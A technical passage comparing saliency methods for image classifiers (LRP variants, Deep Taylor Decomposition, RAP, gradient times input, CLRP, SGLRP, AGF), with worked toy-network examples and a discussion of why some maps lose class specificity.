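For A, the second hidden unit made a negative contribution, so the first receives the whole 3. This splits two to one between the pixels, giving the map (2, 1). The map for B is (1, 2). Both pixels are now positive in both maps, and the maps differ less than they did under the basic rule. In deep networks the difference can almost vanish. Gur and colleagues use this rule for the column they label simply "LRP".

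The newer gamma rule lies between the basic rule and the z+ rule. It replaces each contribution $z_{ij}$ with $z_{ij} + \gamma z_{ij}^+$, which gives positive contributions more weight but keeps the negative ones. With $\gamma = 1$, the toy network's hidden layer receives (4, −1) for A and the pixels receive (2.33, 0.67). As $\gamma$ grows, the result approaches the z+ map.

### The pixel layer

Activations after a ReLU are never negative, but pixel values often are, because software usually shifts and rescales a photograph before feeding it to the network. A value of zero may then mean medium grey, so multiplying a pixel's value by its weight is a poor measure of what the pixel contributed. The bounded rule, also called the z^B rule, uses the lowest and highest values that a pixel can have, $l_i$ and $h_i$:

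$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{c_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} c_{i'j}} R_j, \qquad c_{ij} = \begin{cases} w_{ij}\,(x_i - l_i) & \text{if } w_{ij} \ge 0 \\ |w_{ij}|\,(h_i - x_i) & \text{if } w_{ij} < 0 \end{cases}$$

A pixel's share depends on how much higher the unit's activation is than it would be if the pixel had its least helpful value. Suppose pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and a unit has a weight of 2 on a white pixel and −1 on a black pixel. The white pixel scores 2, and the black pixel scores 1 because a white pixel in its place would have lowered the activation by 1. The rule therefore avoids the black-ball problem of gradient times input.

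People usually combine several of these rules in one network, so "LRP" in a paper or table can mean quite different computations. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (Gu, Yang and Tresp, 2018), which introduced CLRP, used the bounded rule in the first convolutional layer and the z+ rule in all the others. In max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each neighbourhood, it sent all the relevance to the unit that had supplied that value. It skipped biases and normalisation layers. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, a study of tissue images, used the epsilon rule in the fully connected layer and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers.

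### Deep Taylor Decomposition

Bach and colleagues justified their rules mostly by plausibility. Montavon and colleagues then proposed a theory, Deep Taylor Decomposition, from which some of the same rules follow. It starts from a root point $\tilde{x}$, an input similar to the real one for which the function being explained is zero. In a photograph of a building, for instance, the root point might be the same picture with the building blurred out. A first-order Taylor expansion around the root point assigns each pixel a part of the output:

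$$f(x) \approx \sum_p \left.\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_p}\right|_{\tilde{x}} (x_p - \tilde{x}_p)$$

Searching for a good root point for a whole deep network is slow and may fail, and Bach and colleagues had noted that the search can end at an image that looks the same as the original. Montavon and colleagues therefore applied the expansion to one unit at a time, treating the unit's relevance as a function of the activations just below it.

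In this theory, choosing a rule means choosing a root point. The toy network's output unit for A computes $2h_1 - h_2$, and the hidden units are at (3, 3). If the root point is (0, 0), the expansion gives $2 \times 3 = 6$ and $-1 \times 3 = -3$, as the basic rule does. The root point for the z+ rule is found by lowering only the units with positive weights until the score reaches zero, which happens at (1.5, 3). Only the first unit has moved, by 1.5, so the expansion gives $2 \times 1.5 = 3$ and $-1 \times 0 = 0$.

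The choice of rule depends on which input values are allowed. Montavon and colleagues derived the z+ rule for inputs that cannot be negative, and the bounded rule for inputs with a minimum and a maximum. They proved that both rules conserve relevance and never produce negative scores, but the proofs cover only networks with a single hidden layer whose biases are zero or negative.

They also trained such a network on pairs of handwritten digits, to detect a digit from 0 to 3 next to a distractor from 4 to 9. The bounded rule conserved the relevance, as predicted, and its maps fully covered the target digit, though with some blur. Expanding the whole network around its nearest root point lost a large part of the relevance.

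Extending the method to deeper networks requires assuming that a unit's relevance is its activation times a positive constant. Gu and colleagues object to a stricter version, in which relevance equals activation, because they think it holds only at the last layer. Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, raise a more basic problem. For a ReLU network, a first-order expansion is exact only if the root point and the input lie in the same linear region, where the gradient is constant, and the rules don't ensure this. They computed the root points explicitly for 1,000 random inputs to a small, untrained network. None of the four rules they tested always picked a root point with the same gradient as the input, and for the gamma rule only 38.7% of the root points had the same gradient.

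Sixt and Landgraf also proved that if the root points stay fixed under small changes to the input, the procedure reduces to a form of gradient times input. The theory can justify any map if the root points may vary with the input. This undercuts the common claim that LRP maps are reliable because a theory supports them, though it doesn't show that the maps are wrong. The evidence for a particular rule therefore has to come from tests of its maps.

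### Why RAP gives up the usual meaning of the sign

Nam, Gur and colleagues began *Relative Attributing Propagation* (2019, published at AAAI 2020) with a fault they saw in LRP's maps. On a photograph of a dog, they propagated only the positive contributions and then only the negative ones, and both maps highlighted the same parts of the dog. When they combined the two with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, most of the relevance cancelled, leaving small positive and negative spots next to each other.

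Nam and colleagues explain that a very active unit contributes a lot to every unit above it. If it has a positive weight to one upper unit and a negative weight to another, it receives most of the positive relevance from the first and most of the negative relevance from the second, so its total ends up near zero. They argue that such a unit should have high relevance because it played a major role in the layer above.

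Whether this cancellation is a fault depends on what the user wants to know. If a unit raises a class's score by one route and lowers it by another, a net contribution near zero correctly describes what the unit added to the score. RAP instead measures how strongly the unit was involved, whether it raised or lowered the score.

### The three steps of RAP

RAP first passes the logit to the units just below the output. It computes each unit's contribution to the logit, takes the absolute value, and rescales the results so that they add up to the original total:

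$$R_i = |z_i| \, \frac{\sum_k z_k}{\sum_k |z_k|}$$

For A in the toy network, RAP takes the absolute values of the contributions (6, −3) to get (6, 3), then rescales them to a total of 3, which gives (2, 1). The second hidden unit now has positive relevance even though it lowered the logit of A. RAP takes absolute values only at this first step.

In the layers below, RAP sends a unit's full relevance $R_j$ along its positive contributions, as the z+ rule does. It also sends an extra amount $\nu_j$ along the negative contributions, in proportion to their size:

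$$\bar{R}_i = \sum_j \left( \frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}^+} R_j + \frac{z_{ij}^-}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}^-} \nu_j \right), \qquad \nu_j = R_j \, \frac{\sum_{i'} |z_{i'j}^-|}{\sum_{i'} |z_{i'j}|}$$

The lower layer has now received too much relevance. The third step adds up the excess and subtracts it in equal parts from all $\Gamma$ active units of the layer:

$$R_i = \bar{R}_i - \frac{1}{\Gamma} \sum_j \nu_j$$

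This restores the total. It also pushes units that had received little relevance below zero.

For example, a unit with a relevance of 9 might have three active inputs that contribute 8.5, 0.5 and −4.5. The positive contributions add up to 9, so the first two inputs receive 8.5 and 0.5. The negative contribution is a third of the total influence of 13.5, so the third input receives a third of 9, or 3. The inputs now hold 12 in total, 3 more than the unit had, so RAP subtracts 1 from each.

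| | First input | Second input | Third input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | 8.5 | 0.5 | −4.5 |
| Basic rule | 17 | 1 | −9 |
| z+ rule | 8.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| RAP | 7.5 | −0.5 | 2 |

The scores add up to 9 under all three rules. Under RAP, the input with a negative contribution to the unit gets a positive score, and the input with a small positive contribution gets a negative one. **A negative score in RAP means low influence, not evidence against the class.** Nam and colleagues describe it as a relatively low priority for the prediction.

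RAP maps and many LRP maps use red for positive and blue for negative, which makes this difference easy to miss. Blue marks pixels that contradict the class in the tissue study, but in a RAP map it marks pixels that the method ranks as unimportant, which in most photographs means the background.

RAP uses the bounded rule for the last step to the pixels. In the toy network, with black stored as 0, the hidden layer's relevance scores of (2, 1) become pixel scores of (1.67, 1.33) for A. The first layer has no negative weights, so there is no excess to subtract and no score falls below zero. The table shows the toy results for all the rules.

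| Rule | Hidden units, for A | Pixels, for A | Pixels, for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | (6, −3) | (3, 0) | (0, 3) |
| Epsilon, $\varepsilon = 1$ | (4.5, −2.25) | (1.69, 0) | (0, 1.69) |
| Alpha 2, beta 1 | (6, −3) | (6, 0) | (0, 6) |
| Gamma, $\gamma = 1$ | (4, −1) | (2.33, 0.67) | (0.67, 2.33) |
| z+ | (3, 0) | (2, 1) | (1, 2) |
| RAP | (2, 1) | (1.67, 1.33) | (1.33, 1.67) |

RAP's two maps are the most alike, because evidence against a class counts as influence in the same way as evidence for it.

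### How RAP did in its own tests

Nam and colleagues compared RAP with LRP and several gradient methods on the standard networks VGG-16 and ResNet-50. The first test divides the average positive relevance outside a box drawn around the object by the average inside it, so a lower score is better. A second version also penalises negative relevance inside the box and rewards it outside.

| Outside-inside ratio | RAP | LRP, alpha 1, beta 0 | LRP, alpha 2, beta 1 | Guided Backpropagation | Integrated Gradients |
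|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, positive only | 0.341 | 0.474 | 0.524 | 0.427 | 0.827 |
| VGG-16, both signs | 0.252 | – | 0.616 | 1.069 | 1.230 |
| ResNet-50, positive only | 0.166 | 0.429 | 0.299 | 0.296 | 0.698 |
| ResNet-50, both signs | 0.164 | – | 0.302 | 1.035 | 1.195 |

The version with both signs treats negative relevance as a label for background, which suits RAP's definition of negative relevance especially well. The positive-only version is a fairer comparison, and RAP leads there too.

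The second test turns each map into an outline and compares it with a hand-drawn one. The score is the mean intersection over union (mIoU), which divides the area the two outlines share by the area they cover together. On 4,276 ImageNet photographs with VGG-16, RAP scored 62.2%, LRP with the z+ setting 55.8%, LRP with alpha 2 and beta 1 50.9%, and Integrated Gradients 45.9%. On 1,449 photographs from the Pascal VOC dataset, RAP scored 55.6% and LRP with the z+ setting 49.8%.

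The researchers drew these outlines using a threshold of zero for maps with both signs and the mean for positive-only maps. Zero suits RAP because its subtraction step is designed to push weak pixels below zero. In an alpha-beta map, zero separates evidence for the class from evidence against it, and that boundary may not follow the object's edge. Nam and colleagues report that the results were stable with other thresholds, such as the median.

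RAP's ImageNet score was close to those of systems trained specifically to outline objects, which ranged from 57.3% to 64.2%. However, RAP's exact score depends on the set-up. A follow-up paper, *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with Relative Sectional Propagation* (Nam, Choi and Lee, 2020), reports 59.5% for RAP on the same dataset, using a network from a different software library.

The third test, region perturbation, deletes pixels in order of relevance, lowest first, and tracks the network's accuracy. Nam and colleagues used 10,000 correctly classified photographs and set 100 pixels to zero at a time, up to 4,000, or about 8% of a standard 224 by 224 input. Accuracy hardly changed with RAP but fell quickly with the other methods that produce negative scores.

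This supports RAP's claim that its negative pixels matter little. It also counts against the usual reading of the other methods' negative scores as evidence against the prediction, since deleting such evidence should not make a correct prediction wrong. The second conclusion is less certain, because setting scattered pixels to zero creates unnatural images, which can themselves cause errors.

All three tests use only maps that explain the class the network predicted, and two of them check whether the map covers the labelled object. In a photograph with one main object, a method that always highlighted that object would do well whichever class it was supposed to explain. Nam, Choi and Lee, who also co-wrote the original RAP paper, acknowledge in the follow-up that RAP marks objects strongly but does not distinguish between the predicted classes.

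## Is the split between gradient and attribution methods real?

In the table by Gur and colleagues, every method except AGF has a tick for either Gradients or Attribution, but not both. The paper treats gradient and attribution methods as two families that "differ in their underlying concepts". LRP's developers made the same distinction early on, writing in *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* (2016) that LRP "does not use gradients", unlike the backpropagation that trains a network.

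Yet the basic LRP rule and gradient times input gave identical maps for the toy network. Shrikumar and colleagues proved that the two methods agree for a class of networks, including this one. *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors* (Kindermans, Müller and colleagues, 2016) gave a short proof by induction, and *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) derived the result from a more general one.

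### Why basic LRP equals gradient times input

Take a network that contains only linear layers, ReLUs and max-pooling, with no biases. The claim is that in every layer, a unit's relevance equals its activation times the gradient of the target logit with respect to that activation:

$$R_i = a_i \, \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial a_i}$$

At the output this is true by definition, because the target's relevance is the logit itself, and the derivative of the logit with respect to itself is 1. Now suppose the claim holds for all units $j$ in one layer. The basic rule then gives the units $i$ below them

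$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j} \, a_j \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial a_j} = a_i \sum_{j \text{ active}} w_{ij} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial a_j} = a_i \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial a_i}$$

The middle step works because an active ReLU passes on its weighted sum unchanged, so $a_j = z_j$ and the two cancel. An inactive ReLU has zero activation, and therefore zero relevance, and its derivative is also zero, so it drops out of both calculations. The last step is the chain rule. In a max-pooling layer, LRP sends all the relevance to the unit with the largest value, which is also the only unit with a nonzero derivative. The claim therefore holds at every layer down to the pixels.

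The image (2, 1) is a better check on the toy network than (1, 1), because multiplying by the pixel values now changes the result. The hidden units are 5 and 4, and the logit of A is $2 \times 5 - 4 = 6$. Basic LRP gives the hidden units (10, −4). The first unit received 4 from the first pixel and 1 from the second, so its 10 splits into (8, 2). The second received 2 from each, so its −4 splits into (−2, −2). These add up to (6, 0), the same as gradient times input.

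The proof also shows that the shares of 100 and −99, which arise when contributions of 10 and −9.9 nearly cancel, are an artefact of dividing by a small number and then multiplying by it again. The unit's activation is only 0.1, so its relevance is 0.1 times its gradient, and its inputs receive 10 and −9.9 times that gradient. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that gradient times input gives the same result without the division, so it needs no epsilon for stability.

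### Where the equality fails

Biases break the equality only when they are left out of the denominators. Sarpong and Commey write that it fails whenever a network has biases, but the original proofs cover networks whose biases stay in the denominators. Kindermans and colleagues treat a bias as an extra input with a constant value of 1, which takes its own share of the relevance. The denominator is then still the full weighted sum, and it cancels as before. In the earlier example with a bias of −1, this convention gave the same pixel scores as gradient times input, while leaving the bias out gave different ones.

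Activation functions other than ReLU usually also break the equivalence between LRP and input times gradient. Ancona and colleagues proved that LRP with a negligible epsilon equals the input times a modified gradient, in which the ratio $f(z)/z$ replaces the derivative $f'(z)$ of each activation function. For a ReLU, both are 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. For tanh at $z = 2$, the derivative is about 0.07. The ratio is about 0.48, the average slope between 0 and 2, so LRP passes back about seven times as much as the gradient does.

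The sigmoid is worse because its value at zero is 0.5 instead of 0. At $z = 0.01$ its derivative is 0.25, but the ratio is about 50. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP did not produce meaningful maps for networks with sigmoids, and suspected that these large ratios were concentrating the scores on a few pixels. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (Gibaru and Nyiri, 2026) reports that the equality holds for networks of ReLU and max-pooling units but not for ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer image classifier whose hidden values can be negative.

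The z+ and alpha-beta rules break the equality even in a plain ReLU network. For the toy image (1, 1), the z+ rule gave (2, 1) where gradient times input gives (3, 0). The z+ map is still the input times something that resembles a gradient, though. Dividing each unit's relevance by its activation turns the rule into

$$\frac{R_i}{a_i} = \sum_{j \text{ active}} w_{ij}^+ \, \frac{a_j}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}^+} \, \frac{R_j}{a_j}$$

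The chain rule has the same form, with $w_{ij}$ in place of the first two factors. The z+ rule therefore changes backpropagation by deleting the negative weights and shrinking each unit's signal by the ratio of its activation to its positive contributions alone. Gibaru and Nyiri describe basic LRP, the z+ rule and the alpha-beta rule each as an input times a modified backward pass.

Programmers use this to compute LRP in practice. Ancona and colleagues give a five-line function that replaces the derivative of an activation function in TensorFlow. Multiplying the output of TensorFlow's ordinary gradient command by the input then gives the LRP map. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) likewise computes LRP for a forecasting model as input times gradient, in one backward pass with locally modified rules.

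### What the two labels mean

Gur and colleagues themselves define relevance propagation with a partial derivative. Their general rule for a layer $L$ with input $X$ and weights $\Theta$ is, in essence,

$$R_j = \sum_i X_j \, \frac{\partial L_i(X, \Theta)}{\partial X_j} \, \frac{R_i}{L_i(X, \Theta)}$$

Their printed version divides by a sum over all output units, but the conservation they state for the rule requires dividing by each unit's own value, as written here. For a linear layer, the derivative is the weight, so this is the basic LRP rule. Replacing $X$ and $\Theta$ with their positive parts gives the z+ rule, which is the version in the LRP column. If a derivative in the formula were enough for a tick under Gradients, all the LRP variants would have one.

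There is an even stronger case for counting SGLRP as a gradient method. Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019), in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, subtract the relevance of the other classes "using the gradient of softmax". The method has "gradient" in its name, yet its cell in the Gradients row is blank. AGF also starts from a softmax gradient and does get a tick, but it goes on to compute ordinary gradients in every layer, while SGLRP uses a gradient only at the output. This distinction is reasonable, but readers cannot work it out from the row's label.

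The term "attribution" is also ambiguous. Gur and colleagues use it for relevance propagation, but Ancona and colleagues use it for any score that a method assigns to an input feature, with "relevance" and "contribution" as synonyms. By that broader definition, every method that scores individual pixels is an attribution method, so the phrase "gradient-based attribution methods" in their title is not a contradiction. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* introduced Integrated Gradients, yet the method has no Attribution tick in the table.

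Ancona and colleagues distinguish local from global attribution, a division that cuts across the table's two families. Suppose a model predicts future capital as $1.05 x_1 + 10 x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the amounts in two investments. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so the next dollar should go into the second investment. But if the investor put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first accounts for $105,000 of the predicted capital and the second for only $10,000. Plain gradients are local because they measure how the output responds to a small change in each input. Integrated Gradients, gradient times input and LRP are global because they multiply by the input, or by its distance from a baseline, to estimate how much each input contributes to the output. For someone choosing a method, this difference probably matters more than whether its inventors wrote the formula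 with a derivative.

### Four questions instead of two families

Other researchers have also looked for a finer classification. Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020), in *There and Back Again*, fitted several backpropagation methods into a single framework and used it to explain why Grad-CAM fails anywhere except at the last convolutional layer. Sarpong and Commey classify methods by five choices, including the reference input and the path from it to the real one. Four questions are enough for the methods in the 2020 table, but their scheme also has to cover methods that use only the network's inputs and outputs.

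A saliency method may explain a logit, a probability or a loss (the quantity that training minimises), and the choice changes the map. Gur and colleagues define gradients as derivatives of the loss and write that FullGrad and SmoothGrad use these, although both methods originally differentiated a class score. For the toy image (1, 1), the gradient of A's logit is (3, 0), but the gradient of A's softmax probability is (0.75, −0.75). The second value is negative because brightening the second pixel raises B's logit, which lowers A's probability. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss for A is (−1.5, 1.5), with the signs reversed because the loss falls as A becomes more probable.

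**With respect to what?** It may be the pixels, the feature maps of a layer or the biases.

**Does the method alter the backward rule?** Ordinary backpropagation uses the true derivative at each step, while the z+ rule, for instance, does not.

A method might combine the results by averaging over several images, multiplying by the input, taking absolute values, or subtracting one map from another.

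| Method | Output explained | With respect to | Backward rule | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input, basic LRP | Logit | Pixels | Unaltered | Product with the input |
| Integrated Gradients | Probability or logit | Pixels | Unaltered | Average along a path, times distance from baseline |
| SmoothGrad | Logit | Pixels | Unaltered | Average over noisy copies |
| FullGrad | Logit | Pixels and biases | Unaltered | Sum of absolute values over layers |
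| Grad-CAM | Logit | Feature maps of one layer | Unaltered | Weighted sum of feature maps, positive part only |
| LRP (z+ rule) | Logit | Pixels | Negative contributions dropped | Product with the input |
| LRP-αβ | Logit | Pixels | Positive and negative contributions weighted separately | Product with the input |
| RAP | Logit | Pixels | Negative contributions count as influence, excess subtracted evenly | Bounded rule at the pixels |
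| CLRP | Target logit and other logits | Pixels | As for LRP (z+ rule) | Difference of two maps |
| SGLRP | Softmax probability | Pixels | As for LRP (z+ rule) | Difference of two maps |
| AGF | Adjusted softmax probability | Feature maps of every layer, down to the pixels | Unaltered for gradients, altered for relevance | Both merged at every layer |

Basic LRP shares a row with gradient times input here, at least for ReLU networks with any biases kept in the denominators. The 2020 table has no column for basic LRP, and among the methods it covers, the ones with a Gradients tick are exactly those that leave the backward rule unaltered. The ticks are therefore defensible, but "unaltered gradients" would have been a better label.

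### Altered rules as filters on the gradient

The answer to the third question also regroups some methods outside the table. Guided Backpropagation usually counts as a gradient method, because it is ordinary backpropagation with one change: at each ReLU it sets negative backward signals to zero. RectGrad, a related method, keeps a signal only where its product with the unit's activation exceeds a threshold. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, describe both of these and the z+ rule as filters inserted into the gradient calculation. If $r_l$ is the backward signal at layer $l$, $W_l$ holds the weights and $M_l$ switches off inactive ReLUs, then

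$$r_{l-1} = W_l M_l \, r_l \quad \text{(gradient)}, \qquad r_{l-1} = F_l(W_l M_l)\, r_l \quad \text{(filtered)}$$

The filter $F_l$ sets some terms to zero, based on the backward signal in Guided Backpropagation and RectGrad and on the sign of the weight in the z+ rule. Zheng and colleagues call all three negative filtering rules because they remove terms that would make the signal less similar to the layer's activations.

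They proved that a filtered map is approximately a copy of the input image when the network has one hidden layer, enough filters, and random weights that favour no direction. They then replaced the gradient rule with a filtered rule in VGG-16, one layer at a time from the top. Each replacement made the map look more like the photograph, whether the network was trained or had random weights. The resemblance was weaker in the trained network, where the map of a bird kept the bird's edges but lost the leaves and branches behind it.

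Zheng and colleagues conclude that such maps show the information a network uses rather than a score for each pixel. The loss of the background partly supports this. But an untrained network has learned nothing about birds, so a map that resembles the photograph is weak evidence of what a trained network has learned.

The filter description of the z+ rule is also only approximate. As derived above, the rule shrinks each unit's signal by that unit's own ratio. Zheng and colleagues treat this as a single normalising factor and drop it, arguing that software rescales every map before display. Suppose one hidden unit receives 4 from the first pixel and −3 from a third, another receives 4 from the second pixel alone, and the logit is the sum of the two units. The units' activations are 1 and 4, so the z+ rule gives the first pixel 1 and the second 4. The filtered gradient times the input gives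 both pixels 4, and rescaling the whole map cannot turn one result into the other.

### The case for keeping a dividing line

*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) gives the best reason to separate altered from unaltered backward rules. It tested LRP, Guided Backpropagation, RectGrad and several other methods with altered rules on three image classifiers. For every method except DeepLIFT, the maps were largely independent of the weights in the later layers. Those layers decide between classes, so a map that doesn't depend on them cannot explain the decision. For the z+ rule, the paper proves that the product of a long chain of non-negative matrices tends towards one fixed direction, which does not happen with the matrices in a true gradient. For this reason, it counts basic LRP as a gradient method, which splits the LRP family between the two groups.

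DeepLIFT alters the backpropagation rule but keeps the information, so altering the rule does not by itself cause the loss. It lets positive and negative relevance influence each other as they pass back through the network, and when Sixt and colleagues kept the two separate, DeepLIFT lost the information too.

Altered rules are more stable. A gradient jumps whenever a ReLU switches on or off, and basic LRP jumps with it. Under the z+ rule, a unit's signal fades out as its activation approaches zero. When Gibaru and Nyiri added noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 to the image on VGG-16, the basic LRP map changed by 1.5% and the maps from the other rules by 0.06% to 0.11%. Binder and colleagues proved that their bounds on alpha-beta scores do not depend on the size of the network's weights, unlike those for gradients and the epsilon rule. They regard this as robustness and use it to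 explain why LRP maps change so little when the later layers are randomised. Sixt and colleagues regard such small changes as a failure. Their objection is stronger if the map is meant to explain why the network chose one class over another, because a network with random later layers makes different choices.

A method can also lose class sensitivity without altering the backpropagation rule. *Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods* found that keeping only the positive part of gradients makes maps less sensitive to the class, whether a method does so during the backward pass or when it adds up the results. FullGrad computes true gradients but then takes absolute values, which removes the difference between evidence for a class and evidence against it.

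## Why do some methods draw nearly the same map for every class?

Every method in the table by Gur and colleagues starts from the chosen class's score, so two classes can get the same map only if the class information is lost before it reaches the pixels.

LRP maps can lose almost all class specificity. Gu and colleagues applied LRP to three ImageNet classifiers, AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, using the z+ rule in every layer above the first. For each photograph, they drew one map for each of the three most probable classes and a fourth for ten classes picked at random from the top hundred. The four maps were almost identical. Researchers disagree about the cause, and the explanation affects which versions of LRP should have a blank cell under "Class specific".

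### Masks and switches

Gu and colleagues looked for the cause in the forward pass, which determines which ReLUs are active (the mask) and which units win in the max-pooling layers (the switches). Both depend on the photograph but not on the class being explained. LRP sends relevance only to active units and pooling winners, so it reaches the same units whichever class it starts from. Gu and colleagues concluded that the mask and switches determine the map and that the exact relevance values hardly matter.

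They extended the explanation to plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation, which use the same masks and switches. But in the toy network at (1, 1), both hidden units are on, so the masks are the same for A and B. The gradients still differ: (3, 0) for A and (0, 3) for B. Masks determine which units can receive relevance, but not how much each one gets. Sixt and colleagues also reject the explanation for real networks. In their tests, some methods produced clearly different maps for different classes of the same photograph, although the masks and switches had not changed.

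### Products of non-negative matrices

Sixt and colleagues trace the problem to the z+ rule's arithmetic. Passing relevance down through one layer means multiplying a vector by a matrix of shares. Under the z+ rule, no share is negative, and the shares in each column add up to 1 because the rule conserves relevance. Passing relevance through the whole network means multiplying by the product of all these matrices. Sixt and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, such a product approaches a matrix of rank 1 as the chain gets longer:

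$$Z_1^+ Z_2^+ \cdots Z_n^+ \;\to\; c\,\gamma^\top$$

Here $Z_1^+$ belongs to the layer nearest the pixels, and $c$ and $\gamma$ are fixed vectors. Multiplying the rank-1 matrix by any starting vector $v$ gives $c\,(\gamma^\top v)$, the pattern $c$ times a single number. The starting class affects only that number, which for the z+ rule is the total starting relevance, or the logit. A class with a logit of 10 therefore gets the same map as a class with a logit of 5, but twice as bright, and rescaling the maps for display removes that difference.

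The theorem requires the individual matrices to stay below some maximum size and to approach a limit as the chain gets longer. No column of the limit matrix may be zero, and no two columns may be orthogonal. Two non-negative columns are orthogonal only if the corresponding upper units use no lower units in common.

The proof can be pictured geometrically. Each column of the first matrix is an arrow with no negative coordinates, and together these arrows span a cone. Multiplying by a second non-negative matrix replaces the arrows with mixtures of them. The weights are non-negative, so the new arrows lie inside the old cone. Every further layer mixes them again, and the cone narrows towards a single ray. A negative weight could push an arrow outside the cone, which is why dropping negative contributions matters so much. The formal proof tracks the cosine of the widest angle between two columns.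 This cosine never falls and can settle below 1 only in the excluded cases.

The first layer of the toy network gives a small example. At (1, 1), the z+ rule sends two thirds of the first hidden unit's relevance to the first pixel and one third to the second, and the reverse for the second hidden unit:

$$Z^+ = \begin{pmatrix} 2/3 & 1/3 \\ 1/3 & 2/3 \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose a deeper network has several such layers, with all the relevance for class A starting on the first unit and all the relevance for class B starting on the second.

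| Layers passed | Relevance for A | Relevance for B | Gap between the units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 1 | (0.667, 0.333) | (0.333, 0.667) | 0.333 |
| 2 | (0.556, 0.444) | (0.444, 0.556) | 0.111 |
| 3 | (0.519, 0.481) | (0.481, 0.519) | 0.037 |

The difference between the two classes shrinks threefold with every layer. After ten layers, it would be less than 0.00002.

All the weights in this example are positive, so the basic rule would lose the difference just as quickly. The two rules give different results once some weights are negative. If every second layer had weights of 2 and −1, like the output layer of the toy network, instead of 2 and 1, a unit in such a layer would pass down 2 and −1 times its relevance under the basic rule. This would triple the gap and exactly offset the shrinking in the other layers, so the classes would stay fully apart at any depth.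 The z+ rule ignores the −1, so the gap would stay the same in these layers and still shrink threefold in the others. Every ReLU in this network is on, so masks cannot explain why only the z+ rule loses the difference between classes.

### Convergence in trained networks

The theorem applies to an infinite chain of matrices, but VGG-16 has only 16 layers with weights, and their matrices need not approach a limit. Sixt and colleagues therefore simulated chains of random matrices with layer sizes like those of VGG-16. When the entries were non-negative, the columns of the product aligned to within rounding error after seven multiplications, even if half the entries were zero.

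Convolutions slow this convergence. A 1×1 filter never mixes neighbouring positions, so relevance can converge only within each position of the grid. Because 3×3 filters overlap, convergence spreads gradually across the image.

To measure the effect in trained networks, Sixt and colleagues replaced the relevance at a late layer with random numbers and propagated it down as usual. They repeated this with a second set of random numbers and computed the cosine similarity of the two results at every layer. A value of 1 means that the results point in the same direction, so the starting values no longer matter. They tested VGG-16 and ResNet-50 on 200 ImageNet photographs, with five random vectors for each photograph.

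All the methods with altered backward rules except basic LRP and DeepLIFT reached a similarity of at least 0.99. The z+ rule was among the fastest to converge, and its median similarity was above 0.999999 even on a small six-layer network. LRP with alpha 2 and beta 1 also converged, although it keeps negative contributions. With alpha 5 and beta 4, convergence was weaker on VGG-16 but still considerable on ResNet-50, and the maps were noisier.

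This is strong evidence because it uses trained weights and does not depend on which classes are compared. Its limit is that, in convolutional layers, Sixt and colleagues computed the similarity separately for each position. A value near 1 therefore means that the mix of channels at a position no longer depends on the start, but one part of the image could still be brighter for one class than for another.

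#### What follows for RAP

Sixt and colleagues did not test RAP, so we can only infer its behaviour from its formulas. RAP starts with positive relevance and passes it down in non-negative shares, so the argument about non-negative matrices applies until the subtraction step. That step creates negative scores, which formally puts RAP outside the theorem. However, RAP subtracts the same amount from every active unit in a layer, so the class can change that amount but not which units it is subtracted from.

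In the network with alternating layers, some layers have weights of 2 and −1. There, a unit with a relevance of 1 passes 1 to the first lower unit and 1/3 to the second. RAP then subtracts 1/6 from each, leaving 5/6 and 1/6, so the gap shrinks in these layers too.

| Gap between the units after | One pair of layers | Two pairs | Three pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| z+ rule | 0.333 | 0.111 | 0.037 |
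| RAP | 0.222 | 0.049 | 0.011 |

RAP loses class information faster than the z+ rule here because negative contributions increase the relevance it sends. This result from a network with two units per layer is weak evidence about VGG-19, but it agrees with the figure by Gur and colleagues in which RAP produced similar maps for both animals.

### Strong activations

Gur and colleagues argue that the strongest activations dominate a map whichever class it is meant to explain, and so hide the evidence for other objects in the picture. They call this the saliency bias hypothesis.

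Any method that multiplies by activations could plausibly draw similar maps for different classes, because a highly active unit can receive much of the relevance whichever class is being explained. Suppose a unit for dog faces has an activation of 10 and a unit for cat ears has an activation of 2, and the cat logit has weights of 1 and 3 on them. Their contributions are 10 and 6, so the z+ rule assigns 62.5% of the cat logit's relevance to the dog-face unit, despite its smaller weight.

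Gur and colleagues used their own method, AGF, to explain the class "cat" in a photograph for which VGG-19 predicted "dog", and displayed the method's components separately. The component computed from activations highlighted parts of the dog from the fifth convolutional layer onward. It differed from the component computed from gradients mostly in regions like these, outside the requested class.

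This supports the idea that activations carry a bias, but Gur and colleagues also call that bias the underlying reason for the failures that other researchers have found. That seems too strong, because basic LRP also multiplies by activations, yet it did not converge in the tests by Sixt and colleagues. FullGrad is also hard to explain this way, because apart from its pixel term it multiplies gradients by fixed biases instead of activations. Its blank cell probably has more to do with its use of absolute values.

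### Tests with random weights

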